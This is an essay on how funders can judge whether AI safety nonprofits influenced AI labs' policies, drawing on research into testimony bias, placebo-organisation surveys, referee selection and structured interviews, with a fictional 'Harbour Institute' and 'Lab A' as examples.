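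Plans sent to donors can also serve as records. In autumn 2025 METR told its donors that it would assess each company as a whole at regular intervals, initially drawing partly on information requested from the companies. It didn't mention placing its staff inside them. A funder therefore couldn't cite that report as evidence that METR had set out to get embedded evaluators adopted, though the omission doesn't prove that METR had no such plan.

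Predictions are the most useful record and probably the rarest. Before the Harbour Institute starts work, the funder could ask a few well-informed people with no stake in the grant how likely Lab A is to accept outside review by the end of the year without the Institute's help. If they say 70%, the lab's acceptance has a likelihood ratio of at most 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4, and raises belief in the Institute's influence from 50% to no more than 59%. If they say 10%, the ratio could be as high as 10, which would raise belief from 50% to 91%. Forecasters can be badly wrong about a lab's private plans, and an unexpected incident can make any forecast obsolete within a week. But they make their estimates without knowing what the lab will do, which is hard to ignore when estimating the same probability after the announcement.

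## How testimony from lab employees is biased

Records can show when a lab received an idea, but to find out whether anyone there acted on it, a funder will usually have to ask current or former employees. Even honest referees (people whom a funder asks about an organisation's work) can mislead. Some will overstate or understate the organisation's influence, often for reasons they don't notice, and many won't know whether the lab acted on the idea.

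### Why employees give too much credit

Lab employees probably overstate a nonprofit's influence most often out of courtesy. An employee contacted by the nonprofit's funder knows that a lukewarm answer could lead to people losing their jobs, and that praise carries no risk for the employee. People also commonly say a report was "really helpful" when they have only skimmed it.

Friendships and shared careers also bias testimony. People in AI safety move between nonprofits and labs, share offices and go to the same conferences. When a critic attacked Redwood Research online, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, defended some of its work but warned readers that she wasn't really impartial, because she was socially very close to Redwood. She added that three of her employees had come through Redwood's community-building programmes. Barnes was writing about another nonprofit, and she disclosed her ties.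 A lab employee who used to work at METR, or hopes to, would have similar ties, but a funder on a 20-minute call may never hear about them.

An employee who says that critics changed the lab's policy makes the lab look open to outside scrutiny, which helps it with regulators and recruits. This incentive can bias testimony even if nobody lies. For example, OpenAI counted one more METR recommendation as adopted for gpt-oss than METR did. The difference is tiny, but it is in the expected direction.

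Whoever persuaded the lab to let an outside evaluator in will also want the exercise to look worthwhile, especially if the lab paid for it. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should receive fair compensation for their work. That's reasonable, but a manager who approved the payment is not a neutral witness on whether the work was useful.

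Finally, the grantee often picks the referees. Suppose the fictional Harbour Institute dealt with ten people at Lab A, three of whom thought its work had influenced the company. If the funder asks the Institute for three names, it will get those three. Each may describe accurately what they saw, but the funder will hear unanimous agreement when only 30% of the Institute's contacts thought it had influence. Choosing referees in other ways can fix this, but it doesn't remove bias from courtesy or friendship.

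### Why employees give too little

Companies like to present their policies as their own work. Anthropic thanked METR in 2023, for example, but left it out of its 2026 account of how its safety policy spread. Such omissions needn't be malicious, since corporate announcements rarely have much room for the history of ideas. Lawyers may also prefer not to credit outsiders, because acknowledging an outsider's warning about a danger shows when the company knew of it, which could be awkward in a lawsuit. Employees who have heard the official version often enough may repeat it sincerely.

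Confidentiality on either side has a similar effect. METR sorts information, including information about lab relationships and policy work, into six levels of confidentiality (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). An organisation with such a policy may be unable to tell a funder which lab employee to ask, and the employee may be unable to answer. The funder then can't distinguish an organisation with a great deal of secret influence from one with none.

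Labs have also restricted what people can say after they leave. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign lifelong promises not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not mention that the agreement existed. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and it removed the clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it. Non-disparagement terms like these suppress testimony about the cases in which outsiders made the most difference. A former employee bound by the clause could safely have said that OpenAI had always welcomed outside testing, but not that its leadership had resisted testing until a nonprofit embarrassed them into it.

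Employees also forget where ideas came from. For example, someone might put an idea from an outside report on a slide, and colleagues might turn it into a plan. Eighteen months later, staff call the plan "our approach", and the one person who remembers the report may have left.

### Experiments on memory and praise

In *Egocentric Biases in Availability and Attribution*, Ross and Sicoly (1979) asked 37 married couples how they divided responsibility for 20 activities, such as making breakfast and causing arguments. For each activity, each spouse marked a 150-millimetre line running from "primarily wife" to "primarily husband". If both had judged accurately, the shares they gave themselves would have added up to 150 millimetres. The totals exceeded this for 16 of the 20 activities, and 27 of the 37 couples claimed too much overall.

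Vanity can't fully explain the overclaiming, because people also claimed more than their share of responsibility for arguments. Memory seems to matter more. Participants who were asked for examples gave an average of 10.9 things they had done themselves and 8.1 that their spouse had done. Couples whose examples were more lopsided also overclaimed more. In another experiment in the same paper, graduate students gave their former thesis supervisors more credit if the researchers had prompted them to think about what the supervisor did.

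This should carry over to labs fairly well. A lab employee sees even less of a nonprofit's work than one spouse sees of the other's, so the employee will remember many internal meetings and one email with a report attached. If Lab A's staff say they did 80% of the work on a policy and the Harbour Institute claims 40%, the total is 120%, so somebody is overclaiming, but we can't tell who. However, both spouses had undoubtedly contributed, whereas a funder may be asking whether the Institute contributed anything.

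The same bias can also give an outsider too much credit. Lab A's head of safety policy, who received the report and argued for it, will remember her own part in the decision best. If she overstates that part, she will overstate the report's importance too.

Brown and Murphy (1989), in *Cryptomnesia*, studied how people mistake others' ideas for their own. Groups of four took turns naming members of a category, such as musical instruments. Each person then had to recall the items they had named and think of new ones that nobody had mentioned. Although participants were told not to repeat other people's items, about 3% to 9% of responses, depending on the task, were items that someone else had produced. They most often repeated items from the person who had spoken just before them.

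The percentages don't transfer to labs, because naming a trombone takes a second and the test came minutes later, while a lab may spend months adapting a proposal. *Elaboration Inflation* (Stark and Perfect, 2006) studied a situation closer to a lab's. Participants who thought of ways to improve other people's ideas were much more likely, a week later, to claim those ideas as their own than participants who had only imagined them. A competent policy team also improves outsiders' ideas. But the same mechanism applies equally to safety organisations, and the Harbour Institute's director may have picked up the proposal from a lab employee at a workshop and forgotten where it came from.

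*Analysis of the Evaluative Components on the Standard Letter of Recommendation (SLOR) in Emergency Medicine* (Grall, Hiller and Stoneking, 2014) examined praise in 1,457 reference letters for doctors applying to train in emergency medicine. The letters used a standard form that the profession had introduced partly to discourage inflated ratings. On the four-point questions, writers still chose one of the top two ratings 91% of the time and the lowest ratings less than 2% of the time.

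Strong applicants may explain part of this, but when ratings are this skewed, a high one is nearly useless as evidence that an applicant is good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 98% of good applicants and 84% of poor ones receive a top-two rating. That rating has a likelihood ratio of 98 ÷ 84, or about 1.2. A lower rating has a ratio of 2 ÷ 16, or about 0.13, so one lukewarm reference is much stronger evidence than one glowing reference. The same is probably true of testimony from lab employees. They have even less reason to be harsh than referees, who may have to work with the applicant in an emergency room.

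How warmly a recommendation letter reads also depends on who wrote it. *Letters of Recommendation* (Baxter, Brock and colleagues, 1981) found that two letters by the same writer about different applicants agreed more than two letters by different writers about the same applicant. A funder who hears from a referee that an organisation was "very influential" needs to know what else that referee would describe that way.

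### Most employees don't know why leaders decided

All these biases affect employees who know something about how a policy decision was made, but many employees don't. At a lab with thousands of staff, perhaps a dozen people took part in a given decision, and they may have agreed to it for different reasons. A researcher at Lab A can truthfully say that her whole team read the Harbour Institute's report and that the company adopted its main proposal soon afterwards, without knowing that the leadership had made the decision a month before the report arrived.

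People seldom answer "I don't know" when they have a plausible story, and the loss of information is considerable. Suppose a referee who knows why the leadership decided would confirm a true claim 95% of the time and a false one 5% of the time. Her confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 19. Now suppose the funder can't tell who knows, only one referee in five does, and the other four say yes 60% of the time regardless. The probability of a yes is then

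- if the claim is true: 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.67
- if the claim is false: 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.49

and the ratio falls from 19 to about 1.4. Asking more people doesn't help as much as one would hope, since those who are guessing may all be guessing from the same company announcement.

### A survey with an invented organisation

In *Measuring the Influence of Education Advocacy*, Whitehurst, Stuit and colleagues (2013) tried to measure how much credit people give to organisations that did nothing. They studied a 2012 Louisiana law that extended a school voucher programme from New Orleans to the whole state, and asked legislators and political insiders to rate six real advocacy groups and a placebo, an invented group with a plausible name. Because the placebo had no influence, its rating is a zero point for the others. Without a placebo, a survey can rank organisations but can't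 show whether even the top one had any influence.

According to the technical appendix to Brookings' *Measuring the Influence of Education Advocacy*, respondents received 42 cards, each pairing one of the seven organisations with one of six activities: personal communication, political support, grassroots campaigns, media outreach, research material, and seminars and events. They sorted the cards into seven categories from least to most influential. Each category could hold only a limited number of cards, so everyone's ratings formed roughly a bell curve and nobody could rate every group as influential.

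This took about 20 minutes, which was too long for many people. In the seventh week, the researchers sent those who hadn't replied a short form that asked them to place the seven organisations on a scale from 1 to 7. The short form brought in more respondents in three weeks than the cards had in the whole survey.

*Measuring and Understanding Education Advocacy* (Whitehurst, Stuit and colleagues, 2015) extended the work to a voucher bill that failed in Tennessee and a charter school bill that passed in North Carolina after many changes. It replaced the cards with five questions that took about five minutes.

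| State | People invited | Respondents | Response rate | Rate among legislators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana | 194 | 72 | 37% | 20% |
| Tennessee | 250 | 77 | 31% | 17% |
| North Carolina | 263 | 78 | 30% | 23% |

The Louisiana rate is a little flattering, because it counts people who formally declined. Only 61 respondents there rated every organisation.

Those 61 gave the placebo an average score of 2.5 on the seven-point scale. The state's main business association scored 2.7 points higher than the placebo, and three foundation-funded groups scored 1.5 to 2.1 points higher. Two opponents of the law, a teachers' union and an association of school boards, each scored 0.6 points higher. All six differences were statistically significant. Respondents who sorted the cards gave "personal communication" with the placebo's representatives an average score of about 3, although the placebo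 had no representatives.

The figure of 2.5 is partly a result of the design. The bottom category had limited room, so a respondent who recognised the placebo as useless might still have had to place some of its six cards higher. The later surveys are better evidence of undeserved credit because respondents could rate every group as they liked, and 1 meant "no influence". The placebo still averaged about 1.7 in one of the two states and 2.5 in the other.

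Survey ratings also depend on who answers. In Louisiana, the Black Alliance for Educational Options concentrated on black legislators, and political insiders rated it 1.2 points higher than legislators and their staff did. Another group had changed its name, and one of its representatives suspected that legislators no longer recognised it. AI safety organisations change their names too, so a survey about Anthropic's 2023 policy would have to remind people that METR was then called ARC Evals.

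### Whether respondents favour their own side

In 2013, Whitehurst and colleagues reported that respondents rated groups on their own side higher than the other side did. Supporters of the Louisiana law gave the groups that campaigned for it an average of 4.7, while opponents gave them 4.0. Opponents gave the groups that campaigned against it an average of 3.9, while supporters gave them 3.0. The researchers described both gaps as statistically significant.

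In the 2015 report, Whitehurst and colleagues gave the same four averages for Louisiana but said that the differences were not significant. They concluded that respondents generally don't let their own position affect their ratings. The only significant gap they found was in Tennessee, where supporters of the defeated bill rated the losing groups more highly than opponents did. They didn't explain why their finding on Louisiana had changed. One possible reason is that the first analysis treated each rating as a separate observation, while the second treated each person as a single observation.

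The detailed Brookings figures are a reason for caution about both versions. They compare 45 supporters with 10 opponents. The two sides' ratings differ significantly for only one of the six groups, the teachers' union, which opponents rated at 4.5 and supporters at 2.9, and are almost identical for the school boards' association. But ten opponents are too few to rule out a bias, and supporters rated all four of their own groups higher than opponents did, by 0.1 to nearly 1 point.

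Subtracting the placebo's rating corrects for generosity towards organisations in general, but not for partisanship. Opponents of the law rated the placebo a little higher than supporters did (2.9 against 2.5), so the subtraction widened the gap between their ratings of the groups that backed the law. After it, those groups averaged 2.2 points among supporters and 1.1 among opponents, a gap of 1.1 points, up from 0.7.

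### Perceived influence and actual influence

In *Week 9*, a post about innovation in evaluating advocacy, the evaluator Julia Coffman listed the method among a few promising developments. Rogers and Goldrick-Rab (2015) were much more critical of the 2015 report in *Review of Measuring and Understanding Education Advocacy*, published by the National Education Policy Center at the University of Colorado. They accepted that a placebo probably improves on ordinary influence surveys, but objected that the method measures only perceived influence. They also criticised the low response rates and advised against adopting the method until researchers had developed it further.

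Perception affects ratings, and this is the most important point for a funder. A placebo organisation has no friends, reputation or record of victories, so it can't show how much those things add to a real organisation's rating. The 2015 report found that respondents gave more credit to winners, and it treated this as support for the method. But respondents who knew only who had won would produce the same pattern. A group that turned a crushing defeat into a narrow one might have been very effective and still have been rated poorly.

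Respondents to the 2013 survey weren't asked to rate Louisiana's governor, who was, by most accounts, the main reason the law passed. A group can be rated well above the placebo and still have made no difference to the outcome.

The complaint about response rates is fair but less damaging. Most of the people who did not respond were legislators, many of whom might have known little about the groups. The 2015 report found no significant difference between legislators' and insiders' ratings of pro-voucher and anti-voucher groups as a whole. A low response rate would be a bigger problem in a lab survey, because the people with the strictest confidentiality duties, who may be the least able to respond, are often those who know the most.

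Rogers and Goldrick-Rab also noticed that the researchers never reported how many respondents said the placebo had no influence. This omission makes the average hard to interpret. An average of 2.5 could come from everyone giving a vague 2 or 3, or from 5 respondents in 8 correctly giving a 1 while the other 3 give a 5. In the second case, a funder could disregard the other ratings from the respondents who gave a 5.

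| Source of bias | Does subtracting the placebo's rating remove it? |
|---|---|
| Courtesy towards any organisation on the list | Mostly, if respondents believe the placebo exists |
| The lab's wish to look open to outsiders | Partly, since it may raise the placebo's rating too |
| Friendship and shared careers | No |
| Credit for being on the winning side | No |
| Forgetting where an idea came from | No |
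| Confidentiality and non-disparagement terms | No |

### Adapting the survey to a lab

A funder could ask employees of Lab A how much each of several organisations influenced the company's decision to accept outside review, and include a placebo. The question should concern one decision, and a rating of 1 should mean "no influence". As in the later surveys, the funder could first ask how much respondents know about the decision, and add other possible causes to the list, such as a coming law or the lab's own engineers.

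For each respondent, the funder subtracts the placebo's rating from the Harbour Institute's. Suppose 20 people respond, the average lead is 0.8 points and the standard deviation of the leads is 1.6. All these numbers are invented. A paired t-test then gives

t = average lead ÷ (standard deviation ÷ √respondents) = 0.8 ÷ (1.6 ÷ √20) ≈ 2.2

With 20 respondents, *t* has to exceed about 2.1 to be significant at the 5% level, so the Institute's lead is just significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 1.55, or from almost nothing to a lead like those of the foundation-funded groups in Louisiana. An average lead of 0.5 would give a *t* of 1.4, which is not significant. But a survey of this size would detect a true lead of 0.5 only about a quarter of the time, so that result wouldn't show that the Institute lacked influence. An observed lead of 0.5 would need 42 respondents to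 be significant, and few decisions at a lab have that many well-informed witnesses.

Even the significant result could be worthless. Suppose 16 of the 20 know the Institute only by reputation and give it an average lead of 1 point, while the 4 who took part in the decision give it no lead. The average is still (16 × 1 + 4 × 0) ÷ 20 = 0.8, but a funder who spoke only to those four would reach the opposite conclusion.

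The placebo also requires deceiving people who are doing the funder a favour. The deception is mild, but the field is small, and an employee who feels tricked may refuse to help with the next inquiry or warn colleagues against helping. A funder can soften the deception by telling respondents beforehand that the list may include an organisation that doesn't exist, and telling them afterwards which one it was. The warning will make some people more careful, which changes the behaviour the placebo is meant to measure, but a funder that expects honesty from its referees should probably give the warning anyway.

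Lab staff are quite likely to recognise a fake name, because many know most of the organisations in the field and the rest can search for an unfamiliar one in seconds. If half of the 20 respondents spot the placebo and give it 1 instead of 2.5, its average falls by 0.75. Every real organisation's lead over the placebo then rises by 0.75, which is just enough to make an organisation that would otherwise have no lead look significantly influential.

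A placebo name that sounds too familiar causes the opposite error. Whitehurst and colleagues disclosed in a note that they had shortened the placebo in the education surveys, "Road to Educational Achievement", from the name of a real group in Pennsylvania. That group wasn't involved in any of the three states, but a respondent might have heard of it. Many names in AI safety combine "AI", "safety", "policy" and "center", so respondents could easily credit an invented organisation with a real one's work.

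Using a real organisation that has never dealt with the lab, if it agreed to take part, would avoid both the deception and the problem of recognition. But the funder could no longer be certain that the organisation had no influence, since someone at the lab may have read its work. Either version is most useful to a funder comparing many organisations across several labs. To check one claim at one lab, the funder would do better to find two people who were present when the decision was made.

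### METR's rule on donations

An organisation can remove some conflicts of interest before anyone asks for testimony. METR states in *Why donate?* that it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations made at their direction. In an earlier appeal for funds, however, Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. She added that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

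The current rule helps a funder in two ways. A lab employee who gives money to METR has a personal reason to believe that METR achieves something, which makes them a worse referee. METR also doesn't have to worry that a harsh assessment of a company will upset donors who work there. The rule probably costs METR a lot in donations, because lab employees include some of the wealthiest people who care about its work.

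METR has accepted no funding from AI companies, but it has other ties to them. It makes significant use of their models for free, works closely with several labs, and hires from the same small pool of researchers. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR acknowledged that it relies on strong working relationships with companies and that this affected the design of the exercise, including an option for participants to withdraw silently. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but lab employees who are friendly with METR may still be biased in its favour.

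The published wording also mentions employees but not former employees, who may still own shares in a lab. METR also receives money from pooled funds, including Longview's, which may contain gifts from lab employees who didn't choose METR in particular. The funder checking METR's claims may itself depend on donors who work at labs. If it calls someone at Anthropic about METR, it can assume that this person isn't a current donor to METR, but it still needs to ask whether they have donated to METR in the past or used to work there.

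## Choosing and questioning lab employees

The people at a lab who know most about why a policy changed often care a great deal about how others remember it. A funder therefore needs several witnesses with different weaknesses, and should work out before each conversation what that person could have seen. For the invented Harbour Institute's claim that its report led Lab A to accept outside review of its risk reports, the candidates might look like this:

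| Witness | What they can know | What may colour their account |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's drafter | Which texts and comments shaped the wording | Pride in authorship |
| A member of the safety team | When the report arrived and how colleagues received it | Friendship with the Institute; a wish for more outside review |
| The decision-maker | Why the leadership said yes | A wish to look open-minded, or to look as if nobody had pushed them |
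| A sceptic inside the lab | What the objections were and what overcame them | A wish to blame the policy on activists |
| A former employee | Any of the above, up to the day they left | Grievances, loyalty, shares in the lab, or pride in their own past work |
| Staff at Lab B, which did not adopt the idea | Whether they got the same report and why it changed nothing | Rivalry with Lab A |

*Working with interviews in Process Tracing evaluation methods* (Camacho Garland, Beach and Schmitt, 2025) suggests considering who is the better source and who has less reason to misrepresent events. Someone who worked on a programme last year may remember it better than someone who worked on it five years ago. A manager whose funding is at stake may be less open than one who is about to move on. The two criteria often conflict. Lab A's head of safety policy probably knows more than anyone about what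 happened to the report, but she also has the most to gain from saying that she spotted a good idea.

Safety staff may have been campaigning for the change themselves. *Refining advocacy assessment* (Buffardi, Hearn and Tilley, 2017) describes decision-makers who already championed an issue and invited outside groups to apply pressure that insiders couldn't. If Lab A's safety team asked the Institute to write the report, the Institute may still have made a difference, but the initiative came from inside the lab. The funder should ask who contacted whom first.

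A sceptic who opposed outside review but concedes that the report won over the lawyers is a very good witness, because the concession is awkward to make. But sceptics can exaggerate the safety lobby's influence when they complain about it. A funder eager for evidence of influence may mistake a complaint such as "We only did this because of the safety lobby" for a concession.

People at Lab B are useful for comparison, though they can't say why Lab A acted. Camacho Garland and colleagues recommend looking at successes alongside failures when it is unclear what made the difference. If Lab B received the same report, liked it and did nothing because its lawyers objected, the funder knows to ask how Lab A overcame its own lawyers' objections.

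A funder with time for only three conversations should probably talk to someone who took part in the decision, someone who opposed it and someone who has since left the lab.

### Brundage and OpenAI's history of GPT-2

Former employees can publicly contradict a lab's official history, which current staff can rarely risk doing. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reported in October 2024 that Miles Brundage, a long-serving policy researcher, was leaving OpenAI. Within five months he accused the company of rewriting its history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*).

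The dispute concerned GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 but at first released only in part, citing the danger of misuse. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI writes that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view it made sense to treat weak systems with "outsized caution", and OpenAI gives GPT-2 as an example. It now expects gradual progress and favours "iterative deployment", releasing systems and learning from how people use them.

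Brundage, who was closely involved in the discussions about GPT-2, replied that its release had already followed this approach. He wrote that OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared lessons at each stage, and that none of its caution came from expecting a sudden jump.

Anyone can check part of this in OpenAI's 2019 *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. OpenAI released three versions of the model, each larger than the last, in February, in May and with the follow-up. At that point four research organisations were analysing the full model, which OpenAI planned to release within a few months unless their findings or actual misuse gave it reason not to.

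The 2019 text therefore supports Brundage's account of what OpenAI did more firmly than his account of why. It discusses misuse and never mentions AGI, but OpenAI may not have published all its reasons, and Brundage can't have known what every colleague was thinking. He was also defending decisions he had helped to make. In his favour, he praised most of OpenAI's post, which someone with a general grudge would be less likely to do. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

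Suppose a nonprofit claimed to have helped persuade OpenAI to release GPT-2 in stages. On the company's later account, the nonprofit encouraged caution based on a view OpenAI has since dropped, while on Brundage's account it helped start a practice the company still follows. A funder who spoke only to current staff might never hear Brundage's account. Brundage wrote that if he still worked at OpenAI, he would be asking why the post was written that way. Current employees may well have asked the same question internally, out of funders' hearing.

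The disputed passage also seems to have changed. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes a version in which OpenAI "didn't release" GPT-2, whereas the current page has "initially didn't release", which is closer to Brundage's account. Nolan was already quoting other new wording from the passage on 7 March 2025, but without dated copies of the page, nobody can tell whether OpenAI made the change before or after Brundage complained. An admirer who credits him with the edit might therefore be wrong.

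Witnesses also change their minds. One writer defended OpenAI's leadership in an online post against the charge that it dismissed existential risk, citing what leaders had recently told staff. In March 2026 the writer added a notice that many of the post's claims were no longer true of the company, and warned readers about misleading statements from its leadership. A funder should record the date of every statement and ask witnesses what they thought when the lab made its decision, as well as what they think now.

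### Three ways of finding referees

Referees named by the grantee take almost no effort to find but tend to be its admirers. To reduce this bias, the funder can ask the Institute to list everyone at the lab with whom it discussed outside review, and then choose referees from the list.

Finding referees independently takes days. The funder can look for names in the acknowledgements of the lab's papers, in conference programmes and in the public profiles of former employees. Most cold emails will go unanswered, and some will be forwarded to the lab's press office. This method also favours employees who write and speak in public, so it may miss others who affected the decision, such as a lawyer who blocked outside review for two years. It is fair to warn the grantee first, because an unexpected call from its funder could make people at the lab think the grantee is in trouble.

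The funder can also ask each referee who else was involved. This reaches people whom no outsider could identify, and people are more likely to reply after a personal introduction. But people tend to recommend their friends, so if the Institute suggested the first referee, everyone reached this way may be someone who likes the Institute. The funder can reduce this risk by starting with two people who don't work together and asking each for someone who would give a different account.

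Comparing lists from different sources gives a rough idea of how many people the funder has missed. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. Suppose the Institute names six people who took part in the decision, the funder independently finds eight, and four are on both lists. Then

people involved ≈ (6 × 8) ÷ 4 = 12

The two lists contain ten different people, so perhaps two are missing. This estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. But prominent people will tend to be on both, so more than two are probably missing.

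Camacho Garland and colleagues would stop looking for new respondents when further interviews add nothing new and the evaluator is fairly sure of having covered the different groups involved. The second condition matters at a lab because five friends on one team will quickly start giving the same answers.

### Asking what people did

"How much influence did the Harbour Institute have?" is a bad question to put to a lab employee because it leaves them to make the funder's judgement, often with less evidence than the funder has. Camacho Garland and colleagues warn that interviews can lead people to speculate about causes that may not exist. They prefer to ask each person what they did, what they meant by it and how they understood what others did. Their sample questions include "do you recall why you did X" and "did you understand the information provided".

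At Lab A, the head of safety policy can say that she forwarded the report in March because she thought it answered the lawyers' objection. A lawyer can say whether he read it and what he thought of it. Each is describing what they know first-hand, and the funder can combine their accounts to judge whether the report mattered.

People can still be wrong about their own motives. Respondents may forget, give the answer they think the interviewer expects, or "overintellectualize", as Camacho Garland and colleagues put it, so the most important links in a claim of influence need support from more than one source. Camacho Garland and colleagues also recommend assessing each interview straight afterwards, since it may change whom to interview next and what to ask. Senior people may agree to only one conversation, so it is worth waiting to interview them until the questions are precise.

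Camacho Garland and colleagues use an evidence grid, a table with one row per interview and one column for each key episode. A final column records how much the witness knew and how likely they were to be dishonest. These two judgements should be kept separate, because a single "reliability" score would hide the difference between a candid witness who knows little and a well-informed one with a reason to be dishonest.

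### When managers and participants disagreed

The grid comes from an evaluation of a programme that helped migrants return to their countries of origin and find work there. In the programme's job shadowing, officers from local public job agencies spent a few months at a donor-funded advisory centre, where they were supposed to learn what returning migrants need and how to counsel them. The evaluators asked whether the officers had received organised training and got conflicting answers.

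| Interview | Account of the job shadowing | Evaluators' assessment of the witness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manager of the centre | It had a structure and a work plan | Very knowledgeable; some risk of overstating |
| 2. First officer | Some specific training early on, but no structure | Good memory; neutral |
| 3. Second officer | Not very structured | Some inconsistencies; overly positive about the programme and his own role |
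| 4. New manager, some months later | The curriculum was still in progress | Less knowledgeable; less risk of untruth |

The first manager had been in charge of setting up the programme, so he or she knew the most about it and had the most reason to embellish. The evaluators did a follow-up interview rather than side with the officers just because they outnumbered the manager. By then the centre had a new manager, who knew less about the programme but had less to defend, not having set it up. The evaluators also asked the donor organisation for the work plan, and using the interview and the plan together, they could fully reconcile the accounts.

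Camacho Garland and colleagues don't describe what the plan contained. Perhaps the first manager described how the programme was designed, and the officers described how it worked in practice. As the article points out, contradictory accounts needn't mean that anyone is lying.

A similar conflict could easily arise at Lab A if the drafter says that the Institute's report went to the leadership with the proposal, and a member of the leadership remembers no report. Seeing the proposal might settle this quickly, for instance if the report was in an appendix that nobody opened. But the evaluators' question was fairly easy, because a work plan can show whether a programme had a structure. Documents rarely show so clearly why a group of executives changed their minds.

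### A model interview

These questions are for someone who took part in Lab A's decision on outside review. The interviewer doesn't name the Harbour Institute until question 5.

1. What was your part in the decision, and when did you first get involved?
2. How did the policy come about, starting with the first time you remember anyone raising the idea?
3. What stood in the way, and what got it moving again?
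4. Did anything or anyone outside the company affect what you did? What, and when?
5. Did you have any contact with the Harbour Institute or its report? When, and what did you do next?
6. What did you make of the report? Did it contain anything that you or your colleagues hadn't already considered?
7. Is there a draft, slide, email or calendar entry from that time that you could show, or at least check for a date?
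8. Which alternatives did you consider, including doing nothing, and why did you reject them?
9. Just before you saw the report, what did you expect to happen on outside review, and by when?
10. Who would remember this differently? And do you have any ties to the Institute, such as friends, past work or donations?

The first four answers are stronger evidence than the later ones because the respondent doesn't yet know whom the interview is about. Suppose that 60% of participants would mention the Institute unprompted if its report had mattered, and 10% if it hadn't. An unprompted mention then has a likelihood ratio of 6. Failing to mention the Institute has a ratio of 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.44, which counts against the claim but doesn't refute it. Once the interviewer has named the Institute, perhaps 95% would say that the report helped if it did, and 70% if it didn't, which gives a ratio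 of about 1.4. These numbers are invented, but the gap between prompted and unprompted mentions is probably real.

Question 9 is about expectations at the time because respondents are likely to guess if asked "What would have happened without the report?" If a respondent says that a vote on outside review was already planned for June, the funder can ask to see the agenda.

The interviewer should adapt the questions to the witness. They can skip the history with a lawyer who joined only for the last meeting, and should ask someone at Lab B why the lab didn't adopt the idea. Any witness may find out before the interview which organisations the funder supports, and so guess whose claim is being checked. The funder can make guessing harder by asking about two or three policy changes in the same conversation, or by hiring an interviewer with no visible connection to the Institute.

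### Corroborating statements in the Research Excellence Framework

British universities have collected this kind of testimony for years for the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's system for assessing university research. Public funding bodies use the results to help decide how to distribute grants. Universities submit case studies of their research's effects outside academia, with supporting evidence.

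The organisers of REF 2021 advised witnesses to give factual statements, signed and on headed paper where possible. A good statement names the researchers and the work, explains how the witness came to use it, and specifies what changed and when. It also states whether the research was "the main piece of evidence or one of many", which letters of praise usually omit.

The rules also help protect witnesses and allow checks. According to Fast Track Impact's *Latest REF2021 intelligence* (2019), a case study should give only a witness's organisation, position and the claims they can corroborate. Universities could separately submit unpublished details of up to five individuals for each case study. Fast Track Impact's *Everything you need to know about the final REF2021 guidance on impact* adds that the REF team could contact these people, and that universities had to declare whether a witness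 had taken part in producing the impact or was only a "reporter" on it. Funders should require the same declaration.

For the next exercise, REF 2029 (2025) requires the research to have made a "distinct and material contribution" to the impact, meaning that without the research the impact would not have happened or would have been significantly smaller. A case study that fails this test gets no grade.

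The main weakness is that the university making the claim also picks the witnesses, who send their statements to the researchers. The REF 2021 guidance tells witnesses to discuss with the researchers what they contributed before writing. Sheffield Hallam University's *Preparing your REF2021 ICS* advises staff that the claims made will dictate a testimonial's content, so the witness is mostly confirming the university's account.

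Universities also have good reasons to sound certain. Engagement and impact will count for 25% of the overall score, according to Ulster University's *REF 2029 Updated Guidance*. Bournemouth University's *New study published comparing high scoring and low scoring impact case studies* (2020) reports that high-scoring case studies in the 2014 exercise were less likely to express uncertainty than typical academic writing.

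A funder can keep the format but have the referee write directly to the funder, before discussing the claim with the grantee. The funder can then call a few randomly chosen referees to check that they stand by what they wrote.

### The Qualitative Impact Protocol

The Qualitative Impact Protocol (QuIP) deals with the opposite problem, that people tend to praise a project when they know the interviewer is asking about it. Researchers at the University of Bath designed it for development aid, and a company they set up had used it in over 80 studies by February 2024.

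BetterEvaluation's *Qualitative impact assessment protocol* describes interviews by independent researchers in which, where possible, neither the interviewer nor the respondent knows which project the study is about or who commissioned it. The developers call this "double blindfolding" because participants can take the blindfold off at any time. Interviewers ask what has changed in an area of the respondent's life, such as income or health, and then work backwards to the causes. A separate analyst codes each causal claim by whether it names the project, fits its theory without naming it, or concerns something else.

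A standard QuIP study has 24 interviews and four focus groups. Data collection takes about two weeks, and the whole study takes three months. In Uganda, the charity Tearfund used QuIP to study a programme run through local churches. Over half of the respondents named the programme, unprompted, as a cause of positive change in their lives. Respondents also reported losing assets and becoming less productive, which a questionnaire about the programme's benefits might well have missed.

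According to Social Value UK (2021), QuIP is designed to determine what caused a change, not how large it was. BetterEvaluation warns against using it when the outcome is marginal to respondents or they don't clearly understand why it happened. That warning rules out most staff at a lab. Few lab decisions have 24 informed participants, and the people who are informed could probably guess which nonprofit the study concerned.

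A blindfolded interviewer also can't ask about the Institute's report. *Managing relationships in qualitative impact evaluation*, by Goshu, Mvula and colleagues, describes a pilot in Ethiopia and Malawi that followed the blindfolded interviews with a staged "unblindfolding", as a further check on the findings. A funder could do this within one conversation by having an outside interviewer ask the first four questions of the model interview without knowing the grantee's name, then open a sealed note containing the name and ask the rest. Respondents should hear at the start that the interviewer will name an organisation halfway through, and should be free to withdraw their earlier answers once they know which one.

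### What a funder can promise

Lab employees will want to know who will hear what they say. The funder should agree with the referee on one of four levels of confidentiality before the conversation starts, and let the referee choose a stricter one afterwards.

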